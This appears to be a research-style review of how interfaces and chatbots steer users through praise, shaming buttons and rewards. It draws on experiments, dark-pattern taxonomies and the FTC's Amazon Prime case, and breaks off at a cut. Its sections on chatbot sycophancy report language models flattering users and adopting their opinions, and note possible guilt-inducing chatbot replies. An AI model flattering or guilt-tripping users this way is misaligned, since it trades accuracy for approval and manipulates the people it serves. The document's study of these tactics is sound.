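# Praise, Shame and Reward as Ways to Steer Users of Interfaces and Chatbots

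## What praise, shame and reward tactics are and how they are supposed to work

Websites, apps and chatbots often respond to what users do with approval, disapproval or a prize. A fitness app shows "Great job!" after a run. A shop's pop-up window makes anyone who declines a discount click a button saying they like high prices. A game gives coins to players who come back the next day. Teachers, parents and salespeople used these methods long before computers, but software lets companies use them on many more people and measure the results. A company can show one wording to half its customers and another to the rest, count how many comply, and keep whichever sells more. Researchers and consumer regulators mostly discuss these methods as *dark patterns*, or more recently *deceptive patterns*, which are design choices that steer users toward what the provider wants by deceiving, pressuring or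 manipulating them.

### One choice, worded four ways

Suppose a reader of an online newspaper opens the account page to cancel a subscription. The page could present the choice in any of these ways.

| Version | What the page shows | What changes for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Do you want to keep your subscription?" Buttons: "Keep" and "Cancel" | Nothing. The reader weighs the newspaper against its price. |
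| Praising | "You read 42 articles last month. Few people are so well informed." Buttons: "Keep" and "Cancel" | Keeping the subscription now also fits a pleasant description of the reader. |
| Shaming | Buttons: "Keep" and "No, I don't care what happens in the world" | To cancel, the reader has to agree to an insult. |
| Rewarding | "Stay today for a free month and keep your 180-day reading streak." Buttons: "Keep" and "Cancel and lose my streak" | Keeping brings a gift, and cancelling destroys something the reader built up. |

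The shaming version uses *confirmshaming*, which means wording the option to refuse so that choosing it makes the user look foolish, selfish or careless. The neutral, praising and shaming versions offer the same newspaper at the same price and take the same number of clicks, so a reader unaffected by praise or shame would press the same button in each. The rewarding version changes the offer, because a free month is worth money. A *streak*, a running count of consecutive days of use that resets when the user misses a day, has no value outside the app, but people can still mind losing one a good deal.

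A compliment may also inform the reader if it is *contingent praise*, which depends on what the person actually did. Praise based on a true count of 42 articles gives the reader at least a little information. If the newspaper shows the same compliment to someone who opened two articles, it gives no information, though that reader has no way of finding out. Both compliments are *social feedback*, which is approval or disapproval that a machine expresses as if it were a person, while the number 42 shown on its own is not.

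Everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish shame from guilt, and neither do most writers on interfaces. Psychologists usually define shame as feeling bad about oneself and guilt as feeling bad about something one did to another person. The button in the table aims at shame ("I am the sort of person who doesn't care"), while "Cancel and let our reporters down" would aim at guilt. The distinction matters more for chatbots than for buttons, because people feel guilty about hurting someone, and a program with a name, a face and a first-person voice can seem like that person. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, makes much the same distinction between chatbot messages that work on the user's empathy, by making the user feel responsible for the program's simulated distress, and messages that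 work on the user's self-image.

### The proposed mechanisms

The usual explanation of why praise from a web page might work, even though the page admires nobody, is that "computers are social actors". On this view, people apply to machines the social rules they learned with other people, without believing that the machine is a person. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, built the case for this idea in the 1990s. In one experiment from Nass's group, people worked with a tutoring program and then rated how well it had done. Those who rated it on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, as though to spare its feelings, and afterwards they denied that they would ever do this. Joshi and colleagues draw on this research to argue that users may know they are talking to a chatbot and still experience the conversation as socially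 real.

If people do treat machines this way, praise can lead to compliance in two ways. The first is through liking, since people tend to like those who praise them and more readily do what someone they like asks. The second is through reciprocity, the rule that a kindness calls for a kindness in return. A compliment is a kindness that takes very little effort, and in the newspaper example the request follows it within a second. A laboratory experiment with a flattering computer tested the first part of this process. The question arises again on a far larger scale with the *sycophancy* of today's chatbots, a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

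Shame works by making refusal unpleasant. With a neutrally worded button, users cancel whenever they would be better off leaving, but with a shaming one they cancel only if the benefit of leaving outweighs the unpleasantness of pressing the button. Someone who gains the equivalent of three dollars by leaving, and who minds the insult about as much as losing fifty cents, still cancels. The button holds back only people who mildly prefer to leave, and whose benefit from leaving is smaller than their dislike of the insult. Shaming should therefore have large effects where many users are close to indifferent and small ones where they know what they want. Users who cancel anyway still experience the insult, which the company's sales figures don't measure.

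The vocabulary for rewards comes from the psychology of learning. *Reinforcement* is any consequence that makes a behaviour more likely to happen again, and *punishment* is any consequence that makes it less likely. Both are defined by their effect, so a badge that nobody cares about is not reinforcement, even if the designer meant it as a reward. Praise can act as reinforcement and shame as punishment. Strictly, though, the insulting button is more a deterrent than a punishment, because the reader sees the insult before clicking. It counts as punishment only if remembering it makes the reader less inclined to cancel something next time.

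A *variable reward* comes at unpredictable times or in unpredictable amounts. B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists found that animals fed after an unpredictable number of responses kept responding at a high rate, and continued long after the food stopped. Slot machines pay out in the same way. Chatbot replies already vary from one attempt to the next, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that a company could raise engagement by making them vary more, though they name no company that does so.

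Once users have a reward, a company can also steer them by threatening to take it away. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and they later estimated that losses count a little over twice as much. On this account, the newspaper's streak gives the user a small pleasure on each of 180 mornings, but the prospect of it resetting to zero is more painful than any one of those additions was pleasant. Game companies use a harsher version of the tactic, charging players to keep progress they have already made. Joshi and colleagues include this version among their patterns for chatbots because a company could do the same with stored memories or a customised persona, though they had not yet seen a case.

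These tactics can backfire. When people feel pushed, they may feel an urge to reassert their freedom, which the American psychologist Jack Brehm named *reactance* in 1966. It can make the discouraged option more attractive. In the shaming button example, reactance adds a bonus *r* to cancelling, so the reader leaves when *b* is greater than *s* minus *r*. If *r* is larger than *s*, the insult causes some subscribers to leave who would have stayed if the page had been neutral.

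Reactance depends on noticing the pressure. Shame is more likely to provoke it than an older tactic like the pre-ticked box, which works best on people who never see it, because an insulting button can only shame people who read it. The resulting resentment may not appear in the sales figures. Built In, a technology trade site, describes a coffee seller, Majesty Coffee, whose guilt-tripping promotion brought in about as much revenue as the owner had expected, while the firm's net promoter score, a measure of customers' willingness to recommend it, fell by more than 20 percent. This is one owner's account with no comparison group, but it shows why a company that looks only at clicks may misjudge the effect of its tactics.

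### Where the tactics sit in published classifications

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, proposed the term "dark patterns" in a blog post in July 2010. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) distinguished them from ordinary bad design, which results from laziness or error, and asked other designers for examples. His own examples included airlines that slipped insurance into the shopping basket and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. None of his examples involved praise, shame or reward. Shame would also have fitted poorly with his definition of a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things". He now calls that definition a little out of date in *Part 1* of his later book, Deceptive Patterns.

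The list on Brignull's website settled at twelve types, and confirmshaming was the last added, in 2018, according to *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024). The site is now called Deceptive Patterns, and its entry on confirmshaming credits the word to an anonymous source from 2016. Brignull has never claimed that the early list was very systematic. In *Part 3* of Deceptive Patterns, he says that he picked names people would remember and that the list was "more of a rallying cry to action".

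Other sources describe reward tactics, often in games. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) collects types of dark pattern from twenty academic papers and several laws and official reports. One type, "grinding", comes from a 2013 paper on video games and has players repeat tedious tasks so that they stay invested in the game. "Social capital" patterns, from a 2014 work on mobile apps, make users feel that they owe the software their attention. The Norwegian Consumer Council's 2018 study of privacy prompts from Facebook, Google and Microsoft included a type called "Rewards & Punishment".

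By the early 2020s there were too many competing lists of dark patterns to use easily. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified 68 types through a systematic literature search in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*. To reconcile the competing lists, Gray and colleagues took 262 entries from eleven academic, regulatory and practitioner sources and grouped those that meant the same thing. They ended with 65 patterns on three levels, from broad strategies down to particular screen designs. They put confirmshaming under "social engineering", along with countdown timers and low-stock claims. They put gamification, the use of points, badges and similar game elements, under "forced action", and emotional manipulation, which consists of cuteness and positive or negative framing, under "interface interference".

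So the shaming button and the reading streak in the newspaper example belong to different categories, though they look similar, and praise is not listed at all. Praise is probably missing because two of the influential lists grew out of examples that annoyed users had posted on Twitter and Reddit, and people seldom post complaints about being praised.

Joshi and colleagues published a classification of chatbot dark patterns in May 2026 that includes praise, in the form of sycophancy. They began with hundreds of dark patterns from earlier academic work and removed those that could not apply to chatbots. For each of the rest, they worked out what form it might take in a conversation and looked for early evidence in existing products. They then sorted the resulting 37 patterns into five groups. The classification covers both general assistants such as ChatGPT and *companion apps*, which are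 chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants. Gamification and variable rewards are in a group on engagement. Sycophancy, which the three researchers regard as new with chatbots, is in a group on false social and emotional connection, together with confirmshaming and "agents playing on emotions".

The 37 kinds of pattern are ones that could occur in a chatbot, including some for which Joshi and colleagues had found no case. For instance, they write that they have no evidence of companies deliberately targeting users at vulnerable moments. Their examples come from news reports, companies' own pages and test conversations they ran themselves, and they warn that a chatbot may well answer differently the next time. They did not sample conversations or count how often any pattern occurred. The figures they quote for guilt-laden replies to a goodbye come from another team's study.

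Luria nevertheless told a reporter, in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, that the patterns are common and shape the use of all the major chatbots. She may be right, but a taxonomy cannot establish either claim. Researchers have measured how common dark patterns are in older interfaces. One study in the review by Mathur and colleagues found at least one in more than 95 percent of 200 popular Android apps, but that figure covers dark patterns of every sort and does not show how many apps used shame or praise.

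### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Researchers who classify these tactics disagree about what is wrong with them. Mathur and colleagues found nineteen definitions of a dark pattern in the works they reviewed. Eight of them leave out the designer's role, and ten mention neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. Mathur and colleagues also report that some critics see the field as academic handwringing over sales methods that are unsavoury but common on any high street.

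Philosophers distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuading someone means appealing openly to their capacity to make conscious decisions, while coercing them means using force or threats. Manipulation lies between the two because it subverts a person's decision-making, so that the decision is no longer their own. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) places dark patterns in the grey zone between legitimate persuasion and plainly illegitimate methods such as coercion and deception. The dispute is over what makes a tactic in that zone illegitimate, and there are three main candidates.

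Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person being influenced does not recognise. This definition fits insurance slipped into a shopping basket better than it fits confirmshaming. Mathur and colleagues find it difficult to say where the trick lies in a confirmshaming button, since it is often entirely and frustratingly transparent. Either confirmshaming is not manipulation, or manipulation need not be hidden, as the philosophers Allen Wood and Robert Noggle hold. A defender of Susser could answer that the reader sees the insult but not the months of testing that selected it. But that reasoning would make nearly all advertising manipulative, since customers never see the testing behind it either.

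Another proposal is to judge an interface by the user's interest, and to object when it benefits the designer at the user's expense. This explains why the same device can seem harmless in one product and ugly in another. A streak may help someone learn Spanish, which she wanted to do anyway, while a streak in a gambling app benefits the company that runs it. Joshi and colleagues likewise do not consider gamification harmful in itself, but they want companies to avoid playing on users' emotions altogether. The proposal is harder to apply to well-meant pressure. A health service could label a button "No, I'd rather die young than stop smoking" in the patient's interest, and many patients would still feel that it had treated them with contempt. According to Brenncke, European Union rules on dark patterns use the user's autonomy as their standard, which would at least explain why those patients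 object.

The remaining candidate is pressure that works even when the user notices it. Joshi and colleagues say that dark patterns do not depend on unawareness, because reciprocity, a feeling of rapport and the habit of treating machines as people still affect users who know what is happening. Gray and colleagues' scheme also allows for overt coercion. This view easily covers confirmshaming, but it risks covering too much, since any honest request for help puts some pressure on the person who hears it.

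Lewis and Vassileva (2024), in *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies*, support that objection with the example of a program that asks users who enjoy it to consider donating. Some users feel ashamed if they don't give, but Lewis and Vassileva argue that this does not make the appeal a dark pattern, because its purpose is obvious and it hides nothing. Good design often produces feelings, and nobody objects to an interface because it is pleasant to use.

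Lewis and Vassileva argue that when a designer induces an emotion to put users into a state that benefits the designer, the users no longer behave as they normally would. They apply this even to truthful messages. An offer may really end at midnight, but a seller who announces this to cause panic is still, in their view, exploiting the customer. A donation appeal that happens to cause shame is therefore different from an offer announced in order to cause panic.

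This distinction makes sense for two people talking, but it is much harder to apply to software, which may have no intention behind it. *Dark Patterns*, Brignull's early article for web designers in List Apart, explained one reason. Designs that trick people tend to win when a company tests alternative versions against each other, so a firm that trusts its tests can end up with dark patterns that nobody chose. Chatbots add another reason, because a language model generates its replies from statistical patterns and can produce a guilt-inducing sentence that no designer wrote or asked for. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues judge a pattern by what the user experiences, whatever the company intended. Gray and colleagues also set the designer's intent aside.

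If intent can't be established, one can still examine the choice. Mathur and colleagues call designs "asymmetric" if they burden some of the user's options more than others, and they include confirmshaming because it ties guilt to only one answer. By that test, the donation appeal passes as long as it offers a plain "No, thanks", even if some users feel uneasy pressing it, while the newspaper's insulting button fails. The test is less useful for praise, because a compliment leaves both buttons equally easy to press. In that case, one has to ask whether the compliment is true and whether the reader would have received it regardless.

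## Early experiments: a computer that flattered and a robot that disapproved

In the mid-1990s Clifford Nass and B. J. Fogg, a Stanford doctoral student, tested whether it matters if a computer's compliment is true. Fogg later founded a laboratory there for what he called persuasive technology. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) wanted to know whether people are open to flattery from a computer, and whether it affects them the way flattery from a person would.

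### A guessing game with compliments

Forty-one undergraduates, all familiar with computers, played twelve rounds of a guessing game. In each round, the player thought of an animal and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When it guessed wrong, as it usually did, it asked the player to type a question that would help it recognise the animal next time, and then replied to the suggestion.

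Fogg and Nass varied only the reply and what players believed about it. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's thesis that reused the game, describes the three groups. One group got praise for its suggestions after being told several times that the computer based its comments on a comparison with hundreds of other players. Another group also got praise, but the instructions had said that the comments were random and unrelated to what anyone typed. The third group got no evaluation, only an invitation to begin the next round. Fogg and Nass called the first treatment sincere praise and the second flattery, though only the instructions differed.

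After the last round, the players filled in a questionnaire, rating on ten-point scales how well various adjectives described their own feelings, the game and the computer. Players who got praise of either kind felt more powerful and thought they had done better than players who got no evaluation. They also enjoyed the game more and were more willing to go on working with the computer. Players who knew the compliments were random responded much like those who thought they had earned the praise.

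Criticism seems to work differently from praise. Chiasson summarises a version of the experiment in which the computer also criticised players' suggestions. Criticism that players knew was random didn't bother them, but when they believed it, they felt worse about themselves and about the computer. If that is right, a program's praise can work regardless of what the user did, but its criticism affects users only when it seems deserved.

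With thirteen or fourteen people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only large differences. The gap between praise and no praise was probably large among these students, although effects found in small experiments tend to be overestimates. Fogg and Nass therefore had good evidence that random praise can please people who know it is automatic, but little evidence that it pleases them as much as sincere praise. If ratings within a group had a standard deviation of two points, and believing the praise added a point and a half, an experiment of this size would miss that difference about half the time.

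The questionnaire also recorded only feelings and opinions. Players rated their willingness to continue, which doesn't show that they would have continued, and the game never gave them a chance to do what the computer wanted when they were inclined not to. The experiment therefore didn't show whether people who like a flattering computer are more likely to comply with it.

### Returning a favour to a computer

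In a short conference paper, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) acknowledged that research on social responses to computers had shown changes in users' attitudes but not clearly in their behavior. They therefore built an experiment around reciprocity, in which people could repay a computer for its help.

Seventy-six people did two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed, and gave them either very useful results or mediocre ones. In the second, they could do as many colour comparisons as they liked on a computer's screen, supposedly to help it create a palette that matched human perception. Half of them did this on the computer that had run the search, and the other half moved to an identical machine.

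Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer did an average of 11.0 colour comparisons in 104 seconds, while those who moved to another did 5.9 in 60 seconds. Those who stayed also got more comparisons right, perhaps partly because they did more of them, and reported feeling happier. Both groups had received equally good help and worked on identical equipment, so the difference seems to come from feeling indebted to a particular computer.

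The averages are easier to trust than the test statistics beside them. For groups of this size, a t value of 6.83 would give a p-value far below 0.001, but the table lists it only as below 0.01. Some of the numbers are probably mislabelled.

Fogg and Nass also reported what they called retaliation. People who had received mediocre results from a computer and stayed with it made more mistakes on the colour task, and were in a worse mood, than people who moved to a new one. The paper doesn't report that they did fewer comparisons, so "retaliation" may be too strong a word for careless work by annoyed people. Fogg and Nass suggested avoiding the effect by introducing a different agent for later activities, which would reduce some of the users' resentment but wouldn't improve the program's searches. They also pointed out that designers could evoke reciprocity by changing how they present what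 a program already does, without adding anything new. They left the question of when such persuasion is ethical to further research and debate.

People in this experiment did the computer a favour after it had given them useful information. A compliment may create a similar sense of obligation, but the experiment didn't test compliments, and the favour was an easy task that took less than two minutes.

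### Children and praise

Chiasson tested children's responses to a computer's praise and politeness and to being on a team with it, but did not test reciprocity. The study found little evidence of the effects that Nass's group had reported. The children responded positively whether or not the computer praised them, although one might expect praise to affect them more than it affects students, since children happily talk to stuffed animals.

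That enthusiasm makes the result hard to interpret, because praise can't raise ratings much if most children give a computer high marks anyway. Chiasson considers whether children don't respond in this way, whether the effects were too small to detect, or whether problems in the study hid them. An earlier study by Cheryl Campanella Bracken, which Chiasson describes, found the opposite. Children aged eight to ten read a story and answered questions about it, and the computer either praised their efforts or gave neutral replies. The children who got praise liked the computer more, rated their own ability higher, and remembered more of the story. Chiasson concludes that such social touches matter little when the task is trivial. That might explain part of the disagreement, since answering questions about a story is schoolwork and therefore less trivial.

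### A robot in the laundry room

Cees Midden and Jaap Ham, psychologists at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, tried approval and disapproval on a more practical problem, saving electricity. Researchers had been sending households messages about their energy use since the late 1970s. *Using Persuasive Technology to promote sustainable behavior* (Midden, 2013) reports that weekly or monthly messages produced savings of only 3 to 10 percent. The messages came long after the energy was used, and people couldn't tell which appliance had used it. An energy meter built into a washing machine's controls produced savings of 18 percent. Midden and Ham wondered whether a machine that expressed approval or disapproval of the user's choices would save even more.

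Midden and Ham (2014) review four of their experiments in *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent*. In each, participants programmed a simulated washing machine on a screen for a series of jobs, such as washing four pairs of very dirty jeans. They chose the water temperature, spinning speed and other settings, and got feedback on each choice. In most of the experiments, participants were told to clean the clothes properly and use as little electricity as possible.

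Some participants got their feedback from the iCat, a small Philips robot shaped like a stylised cat's head. It could move its lips, eyes and eyebrows and play recorded speech. It had six positive remarks and six negative ones, including "fantastic", "good", "bad" and "awful". Others got factual feedback from an indicator on the display, which showed how many kilowatt-hours their settings would use.

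In the first experiment, which had 33 participants, people who got the robot's comments saved more energy than people who saw only the number. Midden's slides report 47 percent lower energy consumption with social feedback than with factual feedback, but don't give the sample size or method. If the figure comes from this first experiment, each of the three groups had only about eleven people. The figure also describes settings that people chose on a simulated machine just after a researcher had asked them to save energy, so a household with such a robot should not expect similar savings on its electricity bill.

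Midden and Ham noticed another weakness in the comparison. The robot gave users a verdict, such as "awful", while users who saw only a number had to work out for themselves whether they had done well or badly. The robot might therefore have succeeded because of its verdicts, not its face and voice. To test this, the second experiment included participants who got verdicts without a robot. When a setting used a lot of energy, the screen turned red and a buzzer sounded, and when it used little, the screen turned green and a pleasant bell rang. The colour and the sound grew stronger the further the setting was from the middle of the scale. The robot still produced larger savings than either the coloured screen or the kilowatt-hour indicator. Ham and Midden's earlier conference paper, *A persuasive robotic agent to save energy* (2010), reports the same advantage for the robot.

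A machine doesn't have to be very lifelike to have this effect. In a test described in Midden's slides, participants got feedback from either the iCat robot or an ordinary computer, as either speech or coloured light. The robot's body or a voice alone was enough to lower energy use, and combining them didn't lower it further. Midden takes this as a sign that a single human-like cue automatically triggers a social response.

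When he retired in 2015, he explained the robot's advantage more fully in *Persuasive technology for a better world*, an article in the university's news magazine, Cursor. He says that understanding a number of kilowatt-hours takes analytical attention, which people often cannot give while doing something else, but that a remark from something that feels like a person is almost impossible to ignore. Participants had said they would not take such a robot seriously and then changed their settings anyway, much as Nass's participants denied being polite to a computer.

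### Why disapproval changed more than praise

Midden and Ham had not set out to compare praise with blame, but their most striking result was that people cut their energy use more after negative feedback than after positive feedback. The difference was greatest when the feedback came from the robot. In the second experiment, each participant heard only praise or only disapproval, and disapproval again worked better, so its advantage does not depend on contrast with occasional praise. Praise sometimes seemed to encourage people to use more electricity, although this was not a general pattern.

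Midden and Ham begin their explanation with the greater weight people give to bad news. One accident can make a system seem unsafe after years of smooth running, and ignoring a danger usually does more harm than missing an opportunity. Negative feedback also signals that something has to change, though an old objection is that it doesn't show how. They argue that it works when people can easily find a remedy and soon get a chance to use it.

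They tested this idea with 120 participants and sixteen washing jobs. Everyone did the same jobs, but half of the participants did similar ones in a row, such as one load of woollens after another. Disapproval had a greater advantage over praise when successive jobs were similar. Someone the robot has just scolded for washing a woollen jumper too hot can apply the lesson to the next one.

The last of the four experiments concerned competing goals. Most people run a washing machine to get clean clothes, not to save energy, and a hotter wash seems a good way to get them. Midden and Ham reasoned that praise for saving energy might suggest to users that they had done enough and could focus on cleaning again, while disapproval would not.

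In an experiment with 73 students, some had only to save energy, while others also had to clean the clothes. A robot gave all the feedback. The average change in the energy score was -0.05 after praise and -0.16 after disapproval, where a negative number means a saving. Praise had less effect when students also had to clean the clothes, while disapproval kept its effect. This difference matters because users of real products nearly always have some other goal. Praise for saving energy may work best on people who care only about saving energy and hardly need the praise.

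The gap between praise and disapproval may come partly from how Midden and Ham measured it. They compared each choice with the next one. Disapproval followed wasteful settings, and a person who has just chosen a very hot wash can lower the temperature further than a person who has just chosen a cool one, so some savings would have appeared after disapproval even if the robot had been silent. This measure also misses some effects of praise, because a user who takes "fantastic" to mean "carry on like that" and does so shows no change. But this cannot easily explain why disapproval from the robot had more effect than a red screen and a buzzer, since both followed wasteful choices.

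Disapproval can also provoke reactance, which Midden and Ham had seen in other experiments with artificial agents. They suggest that people may still become less defensive when a machine criticizes them than when a person does, though they did not compare the two.

### Smiling and frowning faces on front doors

The best-known trial of approval and disapproval in people's homes used notes hung on front doors rather than a computer. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Wesley Schultz, Jessica Nolan and colleagues, 2007) describes a study of about 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read the electricity meters and left each household a note with its recent consumption, the neighbourhood average and advice on saving energy. On a randomly selected half of the notes, they also drew a face, which smiled if the household had used less than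 the average and frowned if it had used more.

When the notes had no face, the comparison moved both heavy and light users towards the average. Heavy users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, as intended, but light users increased theirs by 0.89. Schultz and his colleagues explain this increase by distinguishing what people commonly do from what they approve of. The neighbourhood average shows only what is common, so a family below it may conclude that it has been going without comforts that everyone else enjoys.

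When light users got a smiling face as a sign of approval for their low consumption, their increase shrank to 0.24 kilowatt-hours a day, too little to distinguish from no change. Heavy users who got a frowning face cut their consumption by 1.72 kilowatt-hours a day.

Some of the rebound may have been unrelated to the notes. A household that uses unusually little electricity in one fortnight, perhaps because the family was away, will tend to use more in the next, and the study had no control group without a comparison. This problem does not affect the estimate of the smile's effect, about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour a day, because light users who got a smiling face and those who did not were equally likely to return to higher use.

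In San Marcos, praise helped households that already used little energy to keep their use low. It could not do this in the washing-machine experiments, where Midden and Ham looked for a change from one choice to the next. That is the wrong measure for an effect that keeps behavior the same.

The effect of the faces is less certain on a larger scale. In 2011 the economist Hunt Allcott analysed trials covering about 600,000 households, in which the company Opower mailed some customers regular reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The reports cut electricity use by 2.0 percent on average. The heaviest tenth of users saved 6.3 percent and the lightest tenth 0.3 percent, so the lightest users as a group did not increase their use. Opower printed two smiling faces for the most economical households and one for others that did better than average. Allcott compared households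 on either side of the cut-offs, which used almost the same amount of electricity but got different ratings. He found no significant difference in what they used afterwards, so the number of smiles did not seem to matter much.

### Compliments from a language model

The Stanford computer had a fixed set of compliments and no opinions. A language model can praise a user's argument in detail, and it can also change its stated position to agree with the user. Both behaviors are called sycophancy, and *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026; first posted in 2025) separated them in an experiment.

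In one experiment, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot always began with a neutral overview of benefits and risks, then asked for the user's opinion. One version then agreed with the user and supplied supporting arguments, while another kept presenting both sides. Each version had either a complimentary or a neutral tone. The complimentary chatbot was warm and used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while the neutral one was professional and avoided praise. Each participant used one of the four combinations, for about six minutes on average.

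Compliments by themselves modestly increased people's sense of human contact with the chatbot (4.10 on a seven-point scale, against 3.56 without compliments), and people who felt this more strongly also tended to trust the chatbot more. Chatbots that came to agree with the user provoked less irritation and resistance than those that kept raising the other side.

Compliments and agreement worked badly together. Sun and Wang asked people whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please, and turned the answers into an authenticity score, again out of seven.

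| Chatbot's manner | Kept presenting both sides | Came round to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Compliments went with a higher score when the chatbot kept its position and a lower score when it adopted the user's opinion. A user who hears "that's a thoughtful concern" and then a counterargument has some reason to think the chatbot isn't simply trying to please. Praise and agreement can each be innocent, but a chatbot that drops its balanced view while admiring the user's judgement seems to have an ulterior motive. One participant compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

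In Sun and Wang's statistical model, compliments raised trust through the sense of human contact, and raised or lowered it through authenticity, depending on whether the chatbot also changed its position. The model cannot prove that authenticity caused the trust, because people rated both in the same questionnaire after the conversation. Users also rated the complimentary chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones, 4.97 against 4.81. The neutral chatbots were more formal, so formality may explain some of the effect.

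The result still qualifies what Fogg and Nass found. Players in the guessing game accepted praise that they knew was random, but the computer had no opinion to abandon and nothing to gain by pleasing them. Sun and Wang's participants, in contrast, could see the chatbot change its position. The neutral chatbot that agreed is probably more worrying, because people found it authentic. One man who had used it was talking to a chatbot instructed to support whatever opinion he gave, but he thought it agreed because he was making good points and did not believe its programming had anything to do with it.

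None of Sun and Wang's four chatbots changed people's opinions of self-driving cars much, and there was no significant change overall. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 73 percent of those who talked to the neutral chatbot that agreed with them kept or strengthened that opinion, compared with 57 percent of those who talked to the neutral chatbot that gave both sides. These figures include people whose opinions did not change at all, and the chatbots rank differently by average size of shift, so the difference is at most a hint that agreement entrenches opinions.

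### Being liked and changing behaviour

In these experiments, praise mostly changed how people felt about a machine, while disapproval changed what they did next. Fogg and Nass's players enjoyed working with a computer that flattered them, and Sun and Wang's participants trusted a warm chatbot more unless it also changed its mind to suit them. The iCat's compliments may have pleased people too, but Midden and Ham warn that such pleasure "does not ensure behavior change". The evidence for this contrast is incomplete, because the guessing game had no behaviour for the computer to correct, and Midden and Ham's review does not report how much people liked the robot that called their choices awful. A single experiment that measured both feelings and behaviour would be more convincing than a comparison of several that each measured one.

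The washing machine task also suited disapproval unusually well. Participants had already accepted the goal of saving energy, could see which setting to change, and could try again within a minute. A conversation about self-driving cars lacks these conditions. It has no agreed right answer, and a chatbot that called the user's opinion awful would mostly start an argument.

For many products, though, the company wants users to come back, and being liked may be enough for that. The players who got compliments were more willing to keep working with the computer, and *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects flattery from today's chatbots with reliance on them. Disapproval is less suitable for this purpose, because customers can object or leave, whereas participants in a laboratory stay until the session ends. When Sacramento's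 public electricity utility began mailing customers comparisons with their neighbours, it gave the heaviest users frowning faces. It dropped the faces after a few customers got upset, the New York Times reported in 2009, even though those customers could not switch to another utility.

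## Decline buttons that shame the user

Confirmshaming puts disapproval on the button a customer has to press to refuse an offer, so the customer sees it before refusing. The frowning faces in Sacramento reached customers after they had used the electricity.

### How companies word the refusal

In confirmshaming, a designer makes the answer the company wants neutral or mildly flattering, such as "Yes, I'd like 10% off", and words the other so that the user has to admit something unflattering to refuse. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) found decline buttons on shopping sites such as "No thanks, I hate fun & games", "No thanks, I like paying full price" and "I hate saving money". Most of the shaming buttons it found were in pop-up windows that offered a discount in return for an email address.

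In each of these, "No thanks" would have been enough. The added words give a reason for declining, and it is nearly always wrong. People close these windows because they don't want more email or haven't yet decided to buy anything, but the window has no button for that. A shopper who clicks "I like paying full price" will pay full price but almost certainly doesn't like it. The first-person wording also makes customers insult themselves. If a shop assistant said "I see you like wasting money", the customer could answer back, but on the website he has to decline by clicking an insult that the shop has written in his voice.

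Amazon used a gentler version on a page that interrupted customers on their way to the checkout and invited them to join Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and streaming. Several variants appear in the *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, filed against the company. One from May 2018 had a large orange button for joining, labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and a small blue link for refusing, labeled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

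"No thanks" is an ordinary polite refusal. "I do not want" then turns a decision about a purchase into a statement of desire, although people often want things that they judge not worth the money. "Fast, free shipping" describes the attraction, but neither the link nor the button mentions that Amazon was selling Prime, a membership with a monthly charge. That charge was $12.99 on some of the pages in the complaint and later rose to $14.99. A customer who understood the offer and decided that the membership cost too much had to say that they did not want free shipping.

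The statement could also be literally false. The judge in the case noted that Amazon told some shoppers they would save money by joining even though their orders were already large enough for free shipping. Those shoppers could decline free shipping on one page and still receive it.

Amazon's link is hardly an insult compared with "I hate saving money". It makes the person who clicks it look a little foolish, but it contains no accusation. The variants in the complaint show that Amazon also had plainer wordings available.

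| Date | Button to join | Link or button to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" | "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" |
| October 2018 | "Start Your 30-Day Prime FREE Trial", or similar | "Continue without the Amazon Prime benefits" |
| February 2020 | "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" | "No thanks, I do not want fast, FREE delivery" |
| July 2020 | "Start Your 30-Day Prime FREE Trial", or similar | "No thanks" |
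| 2023, existing customers | "Get FREE Prime Delivery with Prime" | "No thanks" |
| 2023, new customers | "Sign up for Prime" | "Not right now" |

These examples are not a complete history, because Amazon varied the page from customer to customer, but they show that the longer refusal was a choice. In October 2018 Amazon let people decline without mentioning free shipping, yet in February 2020 some customers still had to explicitly reject free delivery.

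The 2023 page for existing customers no longer had the shaming link, but its banner thanked them for being loyal and told them that Amazon was "giving" them a free month. A request immediately followed this compliment and gift, much like the sequence that Fogg and Nass studied in their reciprocity experiment. Another version of the checkout congratulated people by name once their trial had started, but the same page didn't show what Prime would cost afterwards.

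### How common the buttons are

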